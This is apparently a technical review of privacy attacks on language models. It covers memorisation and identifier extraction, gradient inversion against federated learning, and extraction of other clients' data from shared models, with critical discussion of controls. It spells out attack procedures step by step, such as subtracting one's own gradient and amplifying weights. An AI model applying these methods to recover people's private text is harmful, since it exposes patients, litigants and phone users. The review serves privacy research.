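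Findings conflict on which fine-tuning tasks lead to more memorisation. Earlier work cited by Szep and colleagues found that models memorise more when they learn to write, for example to summarise, than when they learn to classify. Szep and colleagues tested only for names that appear in the input and never in the desired answer, and they extracted the most names from a model trained to classify financial documents. But the base model could already produce most of those names, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the task.

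Phones usually fine-tune models by training adapters, and Xiong and colleagues report that this causes less memorisation than retraining only a model's output layer. A larger adapter may not leak much more. When Szep and colleagues gave an adapter eight times as many weights, the total number of names recovered from hospital letters did not change, although the number of different names rose somewhat.

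### When the model can guess

A model may complete "You can reach Maria Lopez at" with the right email address without having seen it, because many people use their first and last names at gmail.com. Many early studies counted every correct identifier as a leak, so their counts combine memorized identifiers with correct guesses.

Luo and colleagues measured how much of the answer the prompt gives away:

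$$c(s,p) = \frac{\text{length of the longest run of characters shared by } s \text{ and } p}{\text{length of } s}$$

Here $s$ is the identifier and $p$ is the prompt. If the prompt contains a ten-digit fax number and the phone number differs only in its last digit, the overlap $c$ is 0.9. The tested models had trained on a public collection of web text in many languages. Given the text before each identifier, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produced about 1.1 percent of the email addresses and 0.2 percent of the phone numbers. The overlap averaged 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for the ones it missed. It produced almost none of the addresses with an overlap below 0.5.

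When prompts contained strong clues, the models also produced identifiers for people whose data had not been in the training set. The researchers conclude that earlier work greatly overstated how much models memorise.

That is convincing for the models they tested, but ignoring all cases with strong clues can hide real leaks, because the model may also have memorised an address that is easy to guess. The study leaves out fine-tuning, where controls within each experiment can show how much guesswork contributes.

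One such control runs the same prompts on the base model. On the synthetic financial documents, Szep and colleagues' fine-tuned model produced 3,601 correct names and the base model produced 3,402, so the fine-tuned model's count alone would greatly overstate the leak. The number of different names fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 1,758 to 1,720. Many of the names in that dataset are stock names such as "John Doe", which any model might produce.

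The control can also change how an attack's results are interpreted. On hospital letters, a prompt that presented the request as data recovery raised the number of different patient or staff names appearing anywhere in the output from 1,334 to 17,725. The same prompt drew 17,282 names from the base model, so nearly all of the increase could be guesswork. The researchers, however, take the increase as a sign that the plain true-prefix test underestimates memorisation.

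Borkar and colleagues discard every text that the base model can already reproduce exactly. This filter misses text that the base model could almost reproduce, and a little fine-tuning is then enough for the model to reproduce it exactly. Depending on the model and dataset, 1 to 27 percent of the texts they counted as memorised were of this kind.

A comparison with the base model can still mistake learning for memorisation. Imagine fine-tuning a model on a company's emails, where every address consists of an initial and a surname. The model picks up the rule and then guesses addresses better for everyone at the company, including people whose mail was not in the training data. To separate this from memorisation, researchers can set some people aside at random before training and test both groups before and after. They have to set aside whole people, not single emails, because one person's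 address may appear in many emails. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after fine-tuning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| People left out | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The raw figure of 18 percent overstates the leak from fine-tuning, which is 8 percentage points after subtracting the base model's rate. Of these, 5 points come from the general rule, leaving 3 for memorisation of particular people. The general rule can still harm someone, but removing that person's records from the training data would not protect them.

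The most rigorous comparison is between a model trained with a given record and another trained without it. Repeating this for every record would take far too much computation, so researchers train a few models, each without a large part of the data. Planting random strings in the training data largely avoids the need for this comparison, because other people's records don't help a model predict a random string.

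### Why exact matching favours short identifiers

Most extraction tests count only exact copies, so they detect leaks of short strings more easily than leaks of long ones. Suppose a model gets each token of a memorised text right 95 percent of the time. It will reproduce a four-token birth date without error 81 percent of the time, a 50-token passage 8 percent of the time, and a 300-token treatment history about twice in ten million attempts, although it has memorised all three equally well. If it gets one word of the treatment history wrong, the test records no leak, even though the output reveals practically everything.

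Short identifiers are also easier to guess. People under 80 have only about 30,000 possible birth dates, and if a document mentions someone's age, only a few hundred remain. On real hospital documents, Szep and colleagues found that fine-tuning could lower the number of dates and postcodes the model got right, because the base model had already been getting some right with generic guesses.

A study's design can strengthen the bias. In a test on court records, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, had the model generate at most 10 tokens per attempt and counted a hit only if the output began with the complete identifier. They also left out information that is hard to describe or evaluate, such as medical examination reports. These choices suit a study of identifiers. The study found that names, addresses and birthdays are the most exposed types, but it did not measure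 how long passages compare.

Some measures can handle longer text. One uses the number of characters that would have to change to turn the model's output into the original, and the output counts as a match if that number is below a set fraction of the length. Membership inference does not require the model to generate text, so it works as easily on a treatment history as on a birth date. However, it only detects whether the record was used in training and recovers none of its content.

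Control groups are even more important when a test counts near matches as well as exact ones. Two patients who had the same hip operation will have similar treatment histories, so a model that has learned how such histories usually go can produce a near match to a history it has never seen.

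## Reconstructing text from the updates a device sends

In gradient inversion, an attacker takes the update that a client sends during federated averaging and searches for the text that would have changed the global model's weights in exactly that way.

Most of the attacks below assume the simplest case, in which the client takes a single training step and the update reveals that step's gradient. The step uses one batch, a group of texts that the model processes together.

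### Which words the text contained

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a row of numbers in a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry. Finally, an output matrix, also with one row per entry, turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

If the two matrices are separate, the gradient of the input matrix reveals which tokens the text contained. A row can only affect the loss if the model looked it up, so for a token $v$ the gradient of its row is

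$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{\text{in}}_v} = \sum_{i:\, s_i = v} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $e_i$ is its embedding there. For a token that never occurs, the sum is empty and the gradient is exactly zero.

Suppose a phone trains on "biopsy on Thursday", followed by an end marker, and the vocabulary has six words besides the marker. The sizes of the gradients might look like this (the figures are invented):

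| Word | Separate input matrix | One matrix for input and output |
|---|---|---|
| biopsy | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| on | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Thursday | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Friday | 0 | 0.6 |
| lunch | 0 | 0.2 |
| dentist | 0 | 0.1 |

An attacker can read the three words from the middle column without any search, but not their order or how often each occurred. Without the end marker, "Thursday" would be missing, because a model learns nothing from a word with nothing after it to predict. McMahan and colleagues mentioned this leak in their 2016 footnote about typed words. Gupta, Gao and colleagues (2022) add in *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* that, in models with a similar matrix for positions, the non-zero rows of that matrix show the length of the longest text.

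The last column shows what happens when a model uses the same matrix for input and output, a design known as tied embeddings. The output side contributes

$$\sum_i \big(p_i(v) - \mathbf{1}[v = s_{i+1}]\big)\, h_i$$

to the gradient of row $v$. Here $h_i$ is the model's internal state after position $i$, $p_i(v)$ is the probability it gives to $v$ as the next token, and the bracketed term is 1 if $v$ really comes next and 0 otherwise. The model gives every word some probability, so every row changes. "Friday" changes a lot because the model considered it a likely ending.

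Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues note in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (2026) that tied embeddings are standard in small and on-device models. In a model with separate input and output embeddings, they identified 866 of 921 tokens with no false alarms. In GPT-2, whose embeddings are tied, they identified 875 of 906, but only 21 percent of the tokens they picked out had been in the text. Freezing the embeddings during training, as LoRA usually does, eliminates this leak.

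### Matching gradients

The first general attack, published by Zhu, Liu and Han in 2019 and known as DLG, doesn't rely on the embedding matrix in particular. The attacker invents a text $x'$ and a label $y'$ (the answer the model should learn to give), computes the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the client's gradient $g$:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \; \big\lVert \nabla_w L(x', y') - g \big\rVert^2$$

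The attacker starts with random values and repeatedly makes small changes to them to shrink the difference between the update they would produce and the one the device sent. This works well for images because pixel values can change by small amounts. Text is made of separate tokens with nothing in between, so the attacker adjusts the embeddings as if they could take any value, then replaces each with the nearest real token.

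TAG, from 2021, refined the measure of difference and gave more weight to the layers nearest the input. Gupta and colleagues report that DLG and TAG work on only one sentence at a time. The recovered words also tend to be out of order, because a word's embedding depends much more on its identity than on its position.

LAMP, from 2022, alternates between adjusting embeddings and rearranging whole words. It keeps a rearrangement if the gradients match better and a second language model rates the result as fluent. It could recover batches of four sentences. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, point out that LAMP depended on favourable conditions. The attacker knew the exact length of every sentence, and the client had switched off dropout, a common technique that disables random parts of the network during each training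 step. With dropout on, the attacker doesn't know exactly which parts of the network produced the gradient.

Feng and colleagues' own attack, GRAB, works out which parts of the model were disabled as well as the text. They tested it on BERT and similar models, which read a whole text at once. The clients were training these models to classify sentences. GRAB recovered up to 92.9 percent of the training text. With dropout on and the embeddings frozen, it beat the best earlier attack by up to 48.5 percentage points.

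Gupta and colleagues' attack, FILM, reads the set of words off the embedding matrix, then uses the language model under attack to build sentences from them. It does this with beam search, which keeps only the few most probable beginnings as each sentence grows. A final step rearranges phrases and words. In the researchers' illustration, the search produces "The mouse chases the cat", and the rearrangement turns it into the true sentence, "The cat chases the mouse". On GPT-2, FILM could recover a sentence, or large parts of one, from batches of up to 128 sentences. Repeated runs on a batch of 16 recovered about a third of the sentences.

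An attack that uses a language model to find plausible text can also produce false details. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (2023) describes a test of FILM on data with planted secrets. The reconstructed sentences closely resembled the training data, but none contained the secrets. The researchers suspect that the model filled the gaps with plausible alternatives from its earlier training. Such a sentence would still score highly on word overlap, even if the phone number in it were wrong.

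### The subspace check

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, found a way to test words one at a time without guessing whole texts. The method uses the attention layers, in which each token draws on information from other tokens. Inside the model, each token is a list of $d$ numbers, and $d$ is called the model's hidden dimension. Stacking the lists for all $b$ tokens in the batch gives a matrix $Z$ with $b$ rows and $d$ columns. An attention layer multiplies $Z$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get $Q = ZW$, and the gradient of that weight matrix is

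$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the token vectors in $Z$. The columns therefore all lie in the subspace that those vectors span. If $b$ is smaller than $d$, this subspace normally contains the vectors of all the tokens in the batch and practically no others. The attacker can take any candidate vector $z$ and measure its distance from the subspace:

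$$D(z) = \lVert z - \text{proj}(z) \rVert$$

Here $\text{proj}(z)$ is the point in the subspace closest to $z$. A distance of almost zero means that the token was in the text.

With $d = 3$ and two tokens in the text, the subspace is a plane in three-dimensional space. If the plane is the floor, a candidate at (0.4, 0.2, 0.9) is 0.9 above it and can't have been in the text. A wrong candidate would pass only if it happened to lie on the floor.

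DAGER first applies this check to every vocabulary entry at every position, using the first attention layer, and then assembles sentences using the second. In a model that predicts the next word, the state at the fifth token depends only on the first five tokens, so the attacker can extend a correct beginning one token at a time, checking each one, instead of trying every combination of words. The attack is harder on models like BERT, where each token's state depends on the whole sentence.

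Petrov and colleagues report that their attack, DAGER, recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly in experiments with GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and BERT. They measured recovery with ROUGE, a family of scores for the overlap between two texts. DAGER scored above 99 out of 100 on both ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.

The check fails once the number of tokens in the batch reaches the model's hidden dimension. With three tokens in three-dimensional space, the vectors normally span the whole space instead of a plane, so every word in the vocabulary passes. A model with a hidden dimension of 768 reaches this limit at 48 messages of 16 tokens, and one with 2,048 reaches it at 128, so larger models can leak more text through a single gradient.

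### Bigger batches and noisy gradients

Two attacks from 2026 deal with DAGER's main weaknesses, which are large batches and imprecise gradients.

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, address large batches. Their attack uses the geometry of the attention layers to rank likely words, without demanding an exact match, and builds candidate sentences from the best ones. It then models the observed gradient $g$ as a mixture of the gradients $g_j$ of a few candidates:

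$$g \approx \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j g_j$$

To find the set $S$, the attack picks the candidate that best explains the observed gradient, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. After each choice, it recalculates all the weights $\alpha_j$.

Li and Li put the attacker in the server's position and tested GPT-2, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion). The hardest data were film reviews cut off at 512 tokens. On GPT-J, the SOMP attack scored 73.5 with eight reviews in the batch and 76.4 with 16, while the DAGER attack scored 39.2 and 31.6. The main results table labels these scores ROUGE-L, but the appendix lists the same figures for eight reviews as ROUGE-2. Eight reviews of 512 tokens total 4,096 tokens, which equals GPT-J's hidden dimension and would explain DAGER's lower scores. With one review in the batch, both attacks were almost perfect.

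Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, address imprecision. DAGER's check needs a cut-off for what counts as zero distance, and slight errors in the gradient push the right words past it. TIGER has no cut-off. It starts from random embeddings and adjusts them until the resulting states $z^l$, each scaled to length 1, are as close as possible to the subspaces of the first 15 layers:

$$\min \sum_{l=1}^{15} D_l(z^l)^2$$

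The attack replaces each embedding with the nearest real token only at the end. The researchers tested it on 16-token passages from Wikipedia, using Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, which is about the size of a model that runs on a phone. They added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the gradient. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Noise $\sigma$ | TIGER, one passage | TIGER, eight passages | DAGER, eight passages |
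|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8 | 92.2 | 85.8 |
| 0.00001 | 97.4 | 83.9 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 94.1 | 27.8 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 71.1 | 19.4 | 0 |

DAGER's score also dropped to zero when the researchers stored the gradients in a 16-bit format common in AI training, while TIGER's fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 on batches of four. An older attack's failure on noisy or rounded gradients is therefore poor evidence that the text is safe.

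TIGER works only if the attacker knows how many texts are in the batch and how long each one is. For every token, the attack tries 500 random starting points and takes 3,000 steps from each, which is feasible for a company but slow. It also loses its signal as the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension, and the largest test on Gemma 3 used only 128 tokens. On a related model that reads whole texts at once, even the smallest amount of noise cut the attack's score for a single passage from 90.8 to 48.1.

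### An attack by another client

In the attacks described so far, the attacker sees one client's update and is normally the server operator. Shrikanth and colleagues consider an attacker who is an ordinary participant, follows the rules and receives only what every client receives.

The attacker has the global model before and after a round, $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$. With a step size of $\eta$, the average gradient of all $c$ clients is

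$$G = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta}$$

The attacker also knows their own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$ and can remove it:

$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

This residual $R$ is the average gradient of the other clients. For example, suppose three clients have gradients of 1, 4 and 7 for a single weight, so the average is 4. The first client calculates $(3 \times 4 - 1)/2 = 5.5$, which is the average of 4 and 7.

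The formula can't separate the other clients from one another, so the attacker gets one large batch containing all their text. The number of tokens in that batch usually exceeds the hidden dimension, and DAGER's check no longer works above that limit. Shrikanth and colleagues get around this with a four-step loop.

1. *Find the words.* The attacker reads them off the rows of the input-embedding matrix.
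2. *Propose sentences.* Beam search combines the words into candidates. It favours fluent continuations, but its main guide is the output matrix. By the second formula in this section, the gradient in the row for "Thursday" contains the model's internal states at the points where "Thursday" came next. If the state after "the biopsy is on" points in a similar direction, "Thursday" probably followed those words.
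3. *Verify them.* The attacker computes the gradient that each candidate would produce and compares it with the residual, one word at a time. If the sentence was really in the data, its words should all appear at the same strength. If "biopsy" fits at a strength of 0.008 and "Thursday" at 0.03, the words probably come from different sentences. The attack accepts a candidate only if at least three of its words agree, including one near the end.
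4. *Subtract them.* The attacker removes the accepted sentences from the original residual $R_0$:

$$R = R_0 - \sum_{x} \beta_x \nabla L(x)$$

Here $\beta_x$ is the strength at which sentence $x$ appears. The loop then repeats on the cleaner residual and ends when a pass finds nothing new.

In the standard test, four other clients each contributed 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The model was Pythia-160M, which has a hidden dimension of 768, so the 2,048 tokens were about 2.7 times the limit. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes recovered another 49, for a total of 100, and none of the accepted sentences was wrong.

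Shrikanth and colleagues report recovering up to 80.2 percent of sentences exactly when the number of tokens was up to four times the hidden dimension. That figure presumably applies near the four-times limit, because at 2.7 times they report recovering 123 of 128 sentences from the Enron emails and 117 of 128 from medical abstracts and articles. The text recovered from the Enron emails included a street address, phone numbers and a remark about seeing a doctor that morning. Smaller tests took about a minute on a single data-centre GPU, and somewhat larger ones took 11 to 19 minutes.

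DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no complete sentences in any of these tests, even below the limit. This comparison is harsh on them, because DAGER can't recover the last token of a text in next-word prediction, so an otherwise perfect sentence counts as a failure. The new attack still did better in almost all settings on scores that give credit for partial matches.

The attack recovers less as the total amount of text grows, and the amount seems to matter much more than how many people wrote it. With 512 sentences and about 5 times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, it recovered 43.2 percent when the sentences came from 64 clients and 40.8 percent when they came from four. When the token count rose to nearly 11 times the hidden dimension, it recovered only 42 to 76 of the 512 sentences, depending on the dataset. In the largest tests, with up to 65,536 tokens, recovery approached zero.

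Longer texts also make the attack less accurate, so the claim of perfect precision holds only for short ones. With four clients and eight emails each, the attack recovered everything at up to 48 tokens. At 64 tokens, one in five of the sentences it accepted was wrong, and at 96 tokens, one in three was.

### The attack depends on the model's design

The main results come from Pythia and GPT-J, which share an unusual design. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In Pythia and GPT-J the two parts work in parallel on the same input, whereas in most models the feed-forward part works on the attention part's output.

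In the first layer of such a model, the input to the feed-forward part depends only on the current token. The attacker can therefore calculate these inputs in advance for the whole vocabulary and use them to work out what kind of tokens followed each token in the text. This works as long as the number of distinct tokens is below the width of the feed-forward part, which is larger than the hidden dimension. This helps explain how the attack gets past the limit that stops DAGER.

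Only a reduced version of the attack works against a model with the usual design. On GPT-2, which also has tied embeddings, it accepted 57 sentences across all tests, 38 of them correct. It found 15 of 96 sentences in the smallest tests and none when the mixture contained 512. On Mistral-7B, which has the usual design but separate embeddings, it recovered 7 of 32. Most phone models with public designs resemble GPT-2 in both respects, so these lower figures are a better guide to phones than 80.2 percent.

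How the server applies the average can also defeat the attack. The attack recovered 101 of 128 sentences when the server counted clients with more data more heavily, but none when it used an optimiser called FedAdam. FedAdam divides each weight's change by a measure of how large its recent changes have been, which in the first round leaves little more than the sign of the change. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might do better.

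### How much text is mixed together on phones

The table uses the hidden-dimension limit to estimate how well the attacks would work outside the laboratory. It assumes a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, phones that each train on 20 messages of 16 tokens, and hospitals that each train on 32 notes of 200 tokens. These amounts are invented, but the proportions should be realistic.

| Who is looking | Whose text is in the gradient | Tokens | Multiple of the hidden dimension |
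|---|---|---|---|
| Server | One phone | 320 | 0.16 |
| Another client | 50 phones | 16,000 | 7.8 |
| Another client | 1,000 phones | 320,000 | 156 |
| Another client | 4 hospitals | 25,600 | 12.5 |

A server that can inspect individual updates is far below the limit, and the number of phones in the round gives no protection because the server sees each update before averaging. If secure aggregation hides the individual updates, the server is in much the same position as another client.

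In a round of 1,000 phones, an attacking phone would have to search a mixture of updates far larger than any these attacks have handled. With 50 phones, the mixture is within the range where the client attack still recovered some sentences, though the tested model's design favoured the attack. In either case, the attacking phone would also need the global model from two successive rounds, but a phone typically takes part only once in a training task. Someone who enrolled many devices could get around this limit.

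The figure for hospitals is only partly reassuring, because hospitals take part in every round and may send an update after each small batch. With four notes per hospital instead of 32, the multiple falls to 1.6. On the other hand, real notes are much longer than the 16-token sentences on which the client attack did best.

### Several training steps

Phones usually take several training steps before they send an update, but this is weak protection. Li and Li used SOMP to attack GPT-2 after each client had gone through its data ten times, and the reconstructed text still scored about 95 on ROUGE-1. Going through the data 20 times made no clear difference.

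The size of the steps mattered a little more. SOMP scored 99.8 with small steps and 94.5 with steps ten times as large. This makes sense because when the weights barely move, the total change is close to a simple sum of gradients at the starting point. Shrikanth and colleagues found no change in recovery across 20 combinations of step count and step size. Attacks would be more difficult if training on the phone moved the model's weights a long way, but neither study looked for the point at which they fail.

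### Adapters

Phones that fine-tune a large model will mostly train LoRA adapters, whose updates give an attacker much less information. The embeddings are frozen, so the update contains no embedding rows from which to read tokens. DAGER's check still works in principle, but the number of tokens it can handle is now limited by the adapter's rank instead of the hidden dimension. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) puts typical ranks between 1 and 64. Geyko and colleagues used rank 8 on the iPhone, where the check could handle at most eight tokens, fewer than most messages contain.

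The first training step reveals even less. Because LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, the gradient of the other matrix, $A$, is zero too. Only $B$ changes, and its gradient reflects each token only after $A$ has reduced it to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank.

Sami and colleagues show that a malicious server can get around this. With MineGrad, the server alters weights in both the base model and the adapter so that each column of $B$ captures the token at one chosen position. Each layer can then reveal up to $r$ tokens, and different layers can target different positions. In a 12-layer model where the attack can use 11 layers, rank-8 adapters could reveal 88 tokens.

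This attack works only if the client accepts a sabotaged base model, and training on that model may go badly. Sami and colleagues argue that users wouldn't notice, because phones train at night. But a phone's built-in model also writes summaries and answers questions, so users would probably notice the sabotage there. The attack is more plausible if an app downloads a separate model just for training.

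Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, report near-perfect recovery from adapters by a server that follows the rules, in some cases from batches of 128 sentences. Their adapters are of a different kind from LoRA. Each is a small network that sits between the model's layers, narrows the data to fewer numbers and widens it again. Its neurons have both weights $W$ and a bias $b$ (a constant that the neuron adds). If only one token activates a neuron, dividing the two gradients gives exactly that token's vector:

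$$\frac{\partial L / \partial W}{\partial L / \partial b} = z$$

If several tokens activate the same neuron, the result is a mixture of their vectors. The attacker collects the results from all the neurons and applies a subspace check like DAGER's, first to single words and then to candidate sentences.

This attack can recover at most as many tokens as the adapter's narrowest width. In the main experiments that width was half the hidden dimension, far larger than a LoRA rank of 8, and narrower adapters leaked less. Chen and colleagues conclude that lightweight fine-tuning is less private than people assume. Their evidence supports this for wide adapters of the type they tested, but they say the attack would not directly apply to other methods.

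The strongest results for settings where the server and clients follow the protocol don't cover the kind of training that phones are most likely to do. TIGER assumes the attacker has gradients for everything except the embeddings, and Shrikanth and colleagues assume the clients train the full model.

### Added noise

Google's keyboard training adds noise to satisfy differential privacy, and noise weakens all of these attacks to some degree. It weakens the attack by another client most, reducing the number of sentences recovered in the standard test from 100 to none at every noise level the researchers tried. SOMP's score for a single text fell from 78.1 at $\sigma = 0.00001$ to 26.7 at ten times as much noise.

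TIGER withstands noise best, but Kalikman and colleagues tested the attack only up to $\sigma = 0.001$. In a separate fine-tuning test, they found that Gemma 3 answered questions about as well as before until $\sigma$ exceeded 0.01. Noise several times stronger might therefore stop the attack without making the model much worse at answering questions. None of these three studies tested full differentially private training, which also caps each contribution and tracks the total privacy loss. The same amount of noise can also have very different effects depending on the size of the gradients, so noise levels can't be compared directly between studies or with Google's settings.

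## Extracting other participants' data from the shared model

Every client receives the global model, even if nobody can read a client's update. A client can run the model on its own machine as often as it likes, without the server or other clients seeing its prompts.

To extract another participant's data, a client needs to know what text to prompt the model with. A true-prefix test requires the victim's own document, which another hospital or court doesn't have. But institutions of the same kind write similarly. One court's files are full of phrases like "the plaintiff, Zhang, male, born on", and another court's files use the same phrases about different people. A client can therefore prompt the global model with the words that precede identifiers in its own records and see whether the model continues with somebody else's details.

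### An attack on court records

Hu and colleagues tried this on about 16,600 examples from Chinese legal datasets, covering tasks such as summarising judgments and classifying cases. GPT-4o labelled the identifiers using 36 categories, and students checked a subset of the labels. The researchers divided the records among five simulated clients and trained adapters for ten rounds of federated averaging. One client acted as the attacker, but it followed the training rules and only queried the trained model.

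A second client played the victim. Hu and colleagues counted only identifiers that appeared in the victim's records and nowhere in the attacker's, which left 8,870. If $V$ is this set and $E$ is the set of identifiers that the attacker gets the model to produce, the coverage is

$$\frac{|V \cap E|}{|V|}$$

An identifier belongs to $E$ if any output, in response to any prompt, begins with it.

The attacker had 71,006 prefixes of 50 tokens each and ran every one 15 times, for about 1.07 million attempts.

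| Model | Identifiers recovered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,722 | 30.7% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 2,568 | 29.0% |
| GLM4-9B | 2,501 | 28.2% |
| Qwen1-8B | 2,034 | 22.9% |
| Llama3-Chinese-8B | 1,750 | 19.7% |

It hardly mattered which client attacked which. With 10,000 prefixes, coverage was between 10.8 and 13.3 percent for all 20 pairings.

The attacker can create more prompts by shortening each prefix to its last 49 tokens, its last 48, and so on down to one. This produced 3,013,161 different prefixes and raised Qwen1's coverage to 56.2 percent. The highest figure, 56.6 percent, came when the attacker also fine-tuned a private copy of the global model to answer common prefixes with identifiers from its own files. This fine-tuning raised Qwen1's coverage more when the attacker used only the original prefixes, from 22.9 to 28.3 percent, but it slightly lowered Baichuan2's coverage.

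The extra prefixes make extraction much less efficient. With the original set, Qwen1 produced one new identifier for about every 520 attempts. With the large set, the attacker needed 45 million attempts, or about 9,000 per identifier. An institution could supply the computing time, but it would have no easy way to tell which of the 45 million text fragments were real, whereas the researchers could check them against the victim's files. A correct birthday also counts as a hit even if the output doesn't connect it to the right person.

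### Which identifiers came out

The attack mostly recovered addresses, birthdays and names. It recovered workplaces and work histories less often, and it never recovered medication records.

The zero result for medication records is weak evidence that they are safe, because few of them could meet the test's requirement of an exact match within ten tokens.

The ranking of the other types is also hard to interpret because it gives each type's share of the recovered identifiers, not the chance that an identifier of that type is recovered. Court papers routinely give the parties' names and birth dates, so those types could lead the list even if a single birth date were no easier to extract than a single bank account number.

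Birthdays are also easy to hit by luck. With about 30,000 possible dates, someone who drew 50,000 at random would hit any particular one with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{30{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.81$$

At 15 attempts per prefix, about 3,300 prefixes that should be followed by a birthday are enough for 50,000 draws. A model that has no information about the victim's records could therefore recover many of the birthdays in them by chance.

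### What the base models could already produce

Hu and colleagues ran the same prompts on two of the base models. The totals in the last two columns follow from their counts.

| Model and prefixes | Only after fine-tuning | Only before | Both | Total after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1, original set | 682 | 518 | 1,801 | 2,483 | 2,319 |
| Qwen1, large set | 554 | 308 | 4,611 | 5,165 | 4,919 |
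| Baichuan2, original set | 407 | 405 | 2,161 | 2,568 | 2,566 |

With the large set, the base version of Qwen1 produced 4,919 of the victim's identifiers. That is 55.5 percent of the 8,870, almost as many as the study's headline figure of 56.6 percent, from a model that had not been fine-tuned on anyone's court records. (The totals for Qwen1 after fine-tuning are higher than those in the main results, 2,483 against 2,034 for the original set, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

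The researchers treat the 682 identifiers that Qwen1 produced only after fine-tuning as memorised from the clients' data, but the base model produced 518 that the fine-tuned model missed. The outputs are random samples, so even two runs of the same model would each find some identifiers that the other did not. The net gain from fine-tuning was 164 identifiers for Qwen1, or 1.8 percent of the victim's total, and two identifiers for Baichuan2. Actual memorisation may be higher, because fine-tuning could also have stopped the model from producing some identifiers that the base model guessed by chance. Running the base model twice would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

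The masking test also suggests that the model was not mostly repeating identifiers from the fine-tuning data. Hu and colleagues replaced every labelled identifier in that data with asterisks, trained Qwen1 again and repeated the attack. Recovery fell only from 2,034 identifiers (22.93 percent) to 2,017 (22.74 percent).

They suggest two reasons why it didn't: the base models may already have been trained on these judgments, which the Chinese government had published, and the labels may have missed some identifiers. The second reason probably explains little, since the students' check found that the labels caught about 93 percent of identifiers. The retrained model also produced some identifiers that appeared nowhere in the masked data. It could have memorised them in earlier training or guessed them. If the base models did memorise the published judgments, the people named in them have a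 privacy problem, but federated learning did not cause it.

The choice of tasks may also have limited what fine-tuning could add. In three of the five tasks, the right answer is just a letter or a type of case. If the training scored only the answers, as fine-tuning often does, the model never had to predict most of the identifiers in the case files.

In a preliminary test, the researchers gave the models the true beginnings of training examples and found some evidence of memorisation. The federated models' continuations were closer to the originals than the base model's, though not as close as those of a model trained on all the records in one place. However, learning how court summaries are usually worded would also bring the continuations closer to the originals.

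### Llama 2 and OLMo 2

To rule out the possibility that the models had learned the text before fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues also attacked Llama 2 and OLMo 2, which they say were not trained on Chinese legal documents. After a single round of federated fine-tuning, coverage was 26.4 percent for Llama 2 and 23.0 percent for OLMo 2, about the same as for the Chinese models. They conclude that earlier training alone does not explain their findings.

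These tests weaken that explanation, since a model can't reproduce from memory judgments it wasn't trained on, but they don't rule out guessing. One round of training on court files may be enough for a model to learn what Chinese names, dates and addresses look like, and it could then produce real ones by chance over a million attempts. One round also gave as much coverage as ten rounds gave other models, which is slight evidence against memorisation because repetition usually increases it.

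The study gives no base-model results for Llama 2 or OLMo 2. Such results would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on little Chinese text would guess badly whether or not memorisation explained the fine-tuned model's results. A better control would fine-tune the same model on only the other four clients' records. If coverage stayed near 26 percent, the victim's participation would have exposed almost nothing extra. Without that test, it is unclear how many of the recovered identifiers the models learned from the victim's records.

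### Older versions of the model

Planted strings avoid most of this uncertainty. In *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues added 200 strings with invented phone numbers, credit card numbers, email addresses and postal addresses to a large collection of Wikipedia articles. They simulated 100 clients, and between one and ten of these held the planted strings. The server picked 20 clients in each of 700 rounds.

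Exposure of the strings rose in rounds when a victim took part, then fell until the next such round. In one run, the server picked no victim after round 650, and exposure kept falling until training ended. An attacker may therefore learn less from the final model than from an earlier one. In a membership inference test on BERT, the attacker recognised 49 of the 200 strings using the final model and 69 using models from the victims' rounds.

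An attacker who is an ordinary client doesn't know when the victims took part. Rashid and colleagues get around this in four steps.

1. *Save the models.* The attacker keeps the global model from each round it takes part in.
2. *Find the victims' rounds.* The attacker fine-tunes the base model once on 1,622 jokes and once on the jokes plus 100 invented sensitive sentences. Text full of digits and unusual strings mainly changes the feed-forward parts of the last few layers, so the attacker looks for saved models with the same pattern of changes. With a single victim, this found 86 percent of the victim's rounds, and 82 percent of the rounds it picked were correct.
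3. *Amplify the changes.* The attacker alters the weights in those layers to strengthen the memory.
4. *Ask.* The attacker supplies the words before each secret and takes the model's three best continuations.

The simpler of their two methods for the third step compares the selected weights $W_0$ of a saved model with the same weights $W_{\text{ref}}$ of the model trained only on jokes. It then adjusts $W$, starting from $W_0$, to maximise

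$$(W_0 - W_{\text{ref}}) \cdot (W - W_{\text{ref}})$$

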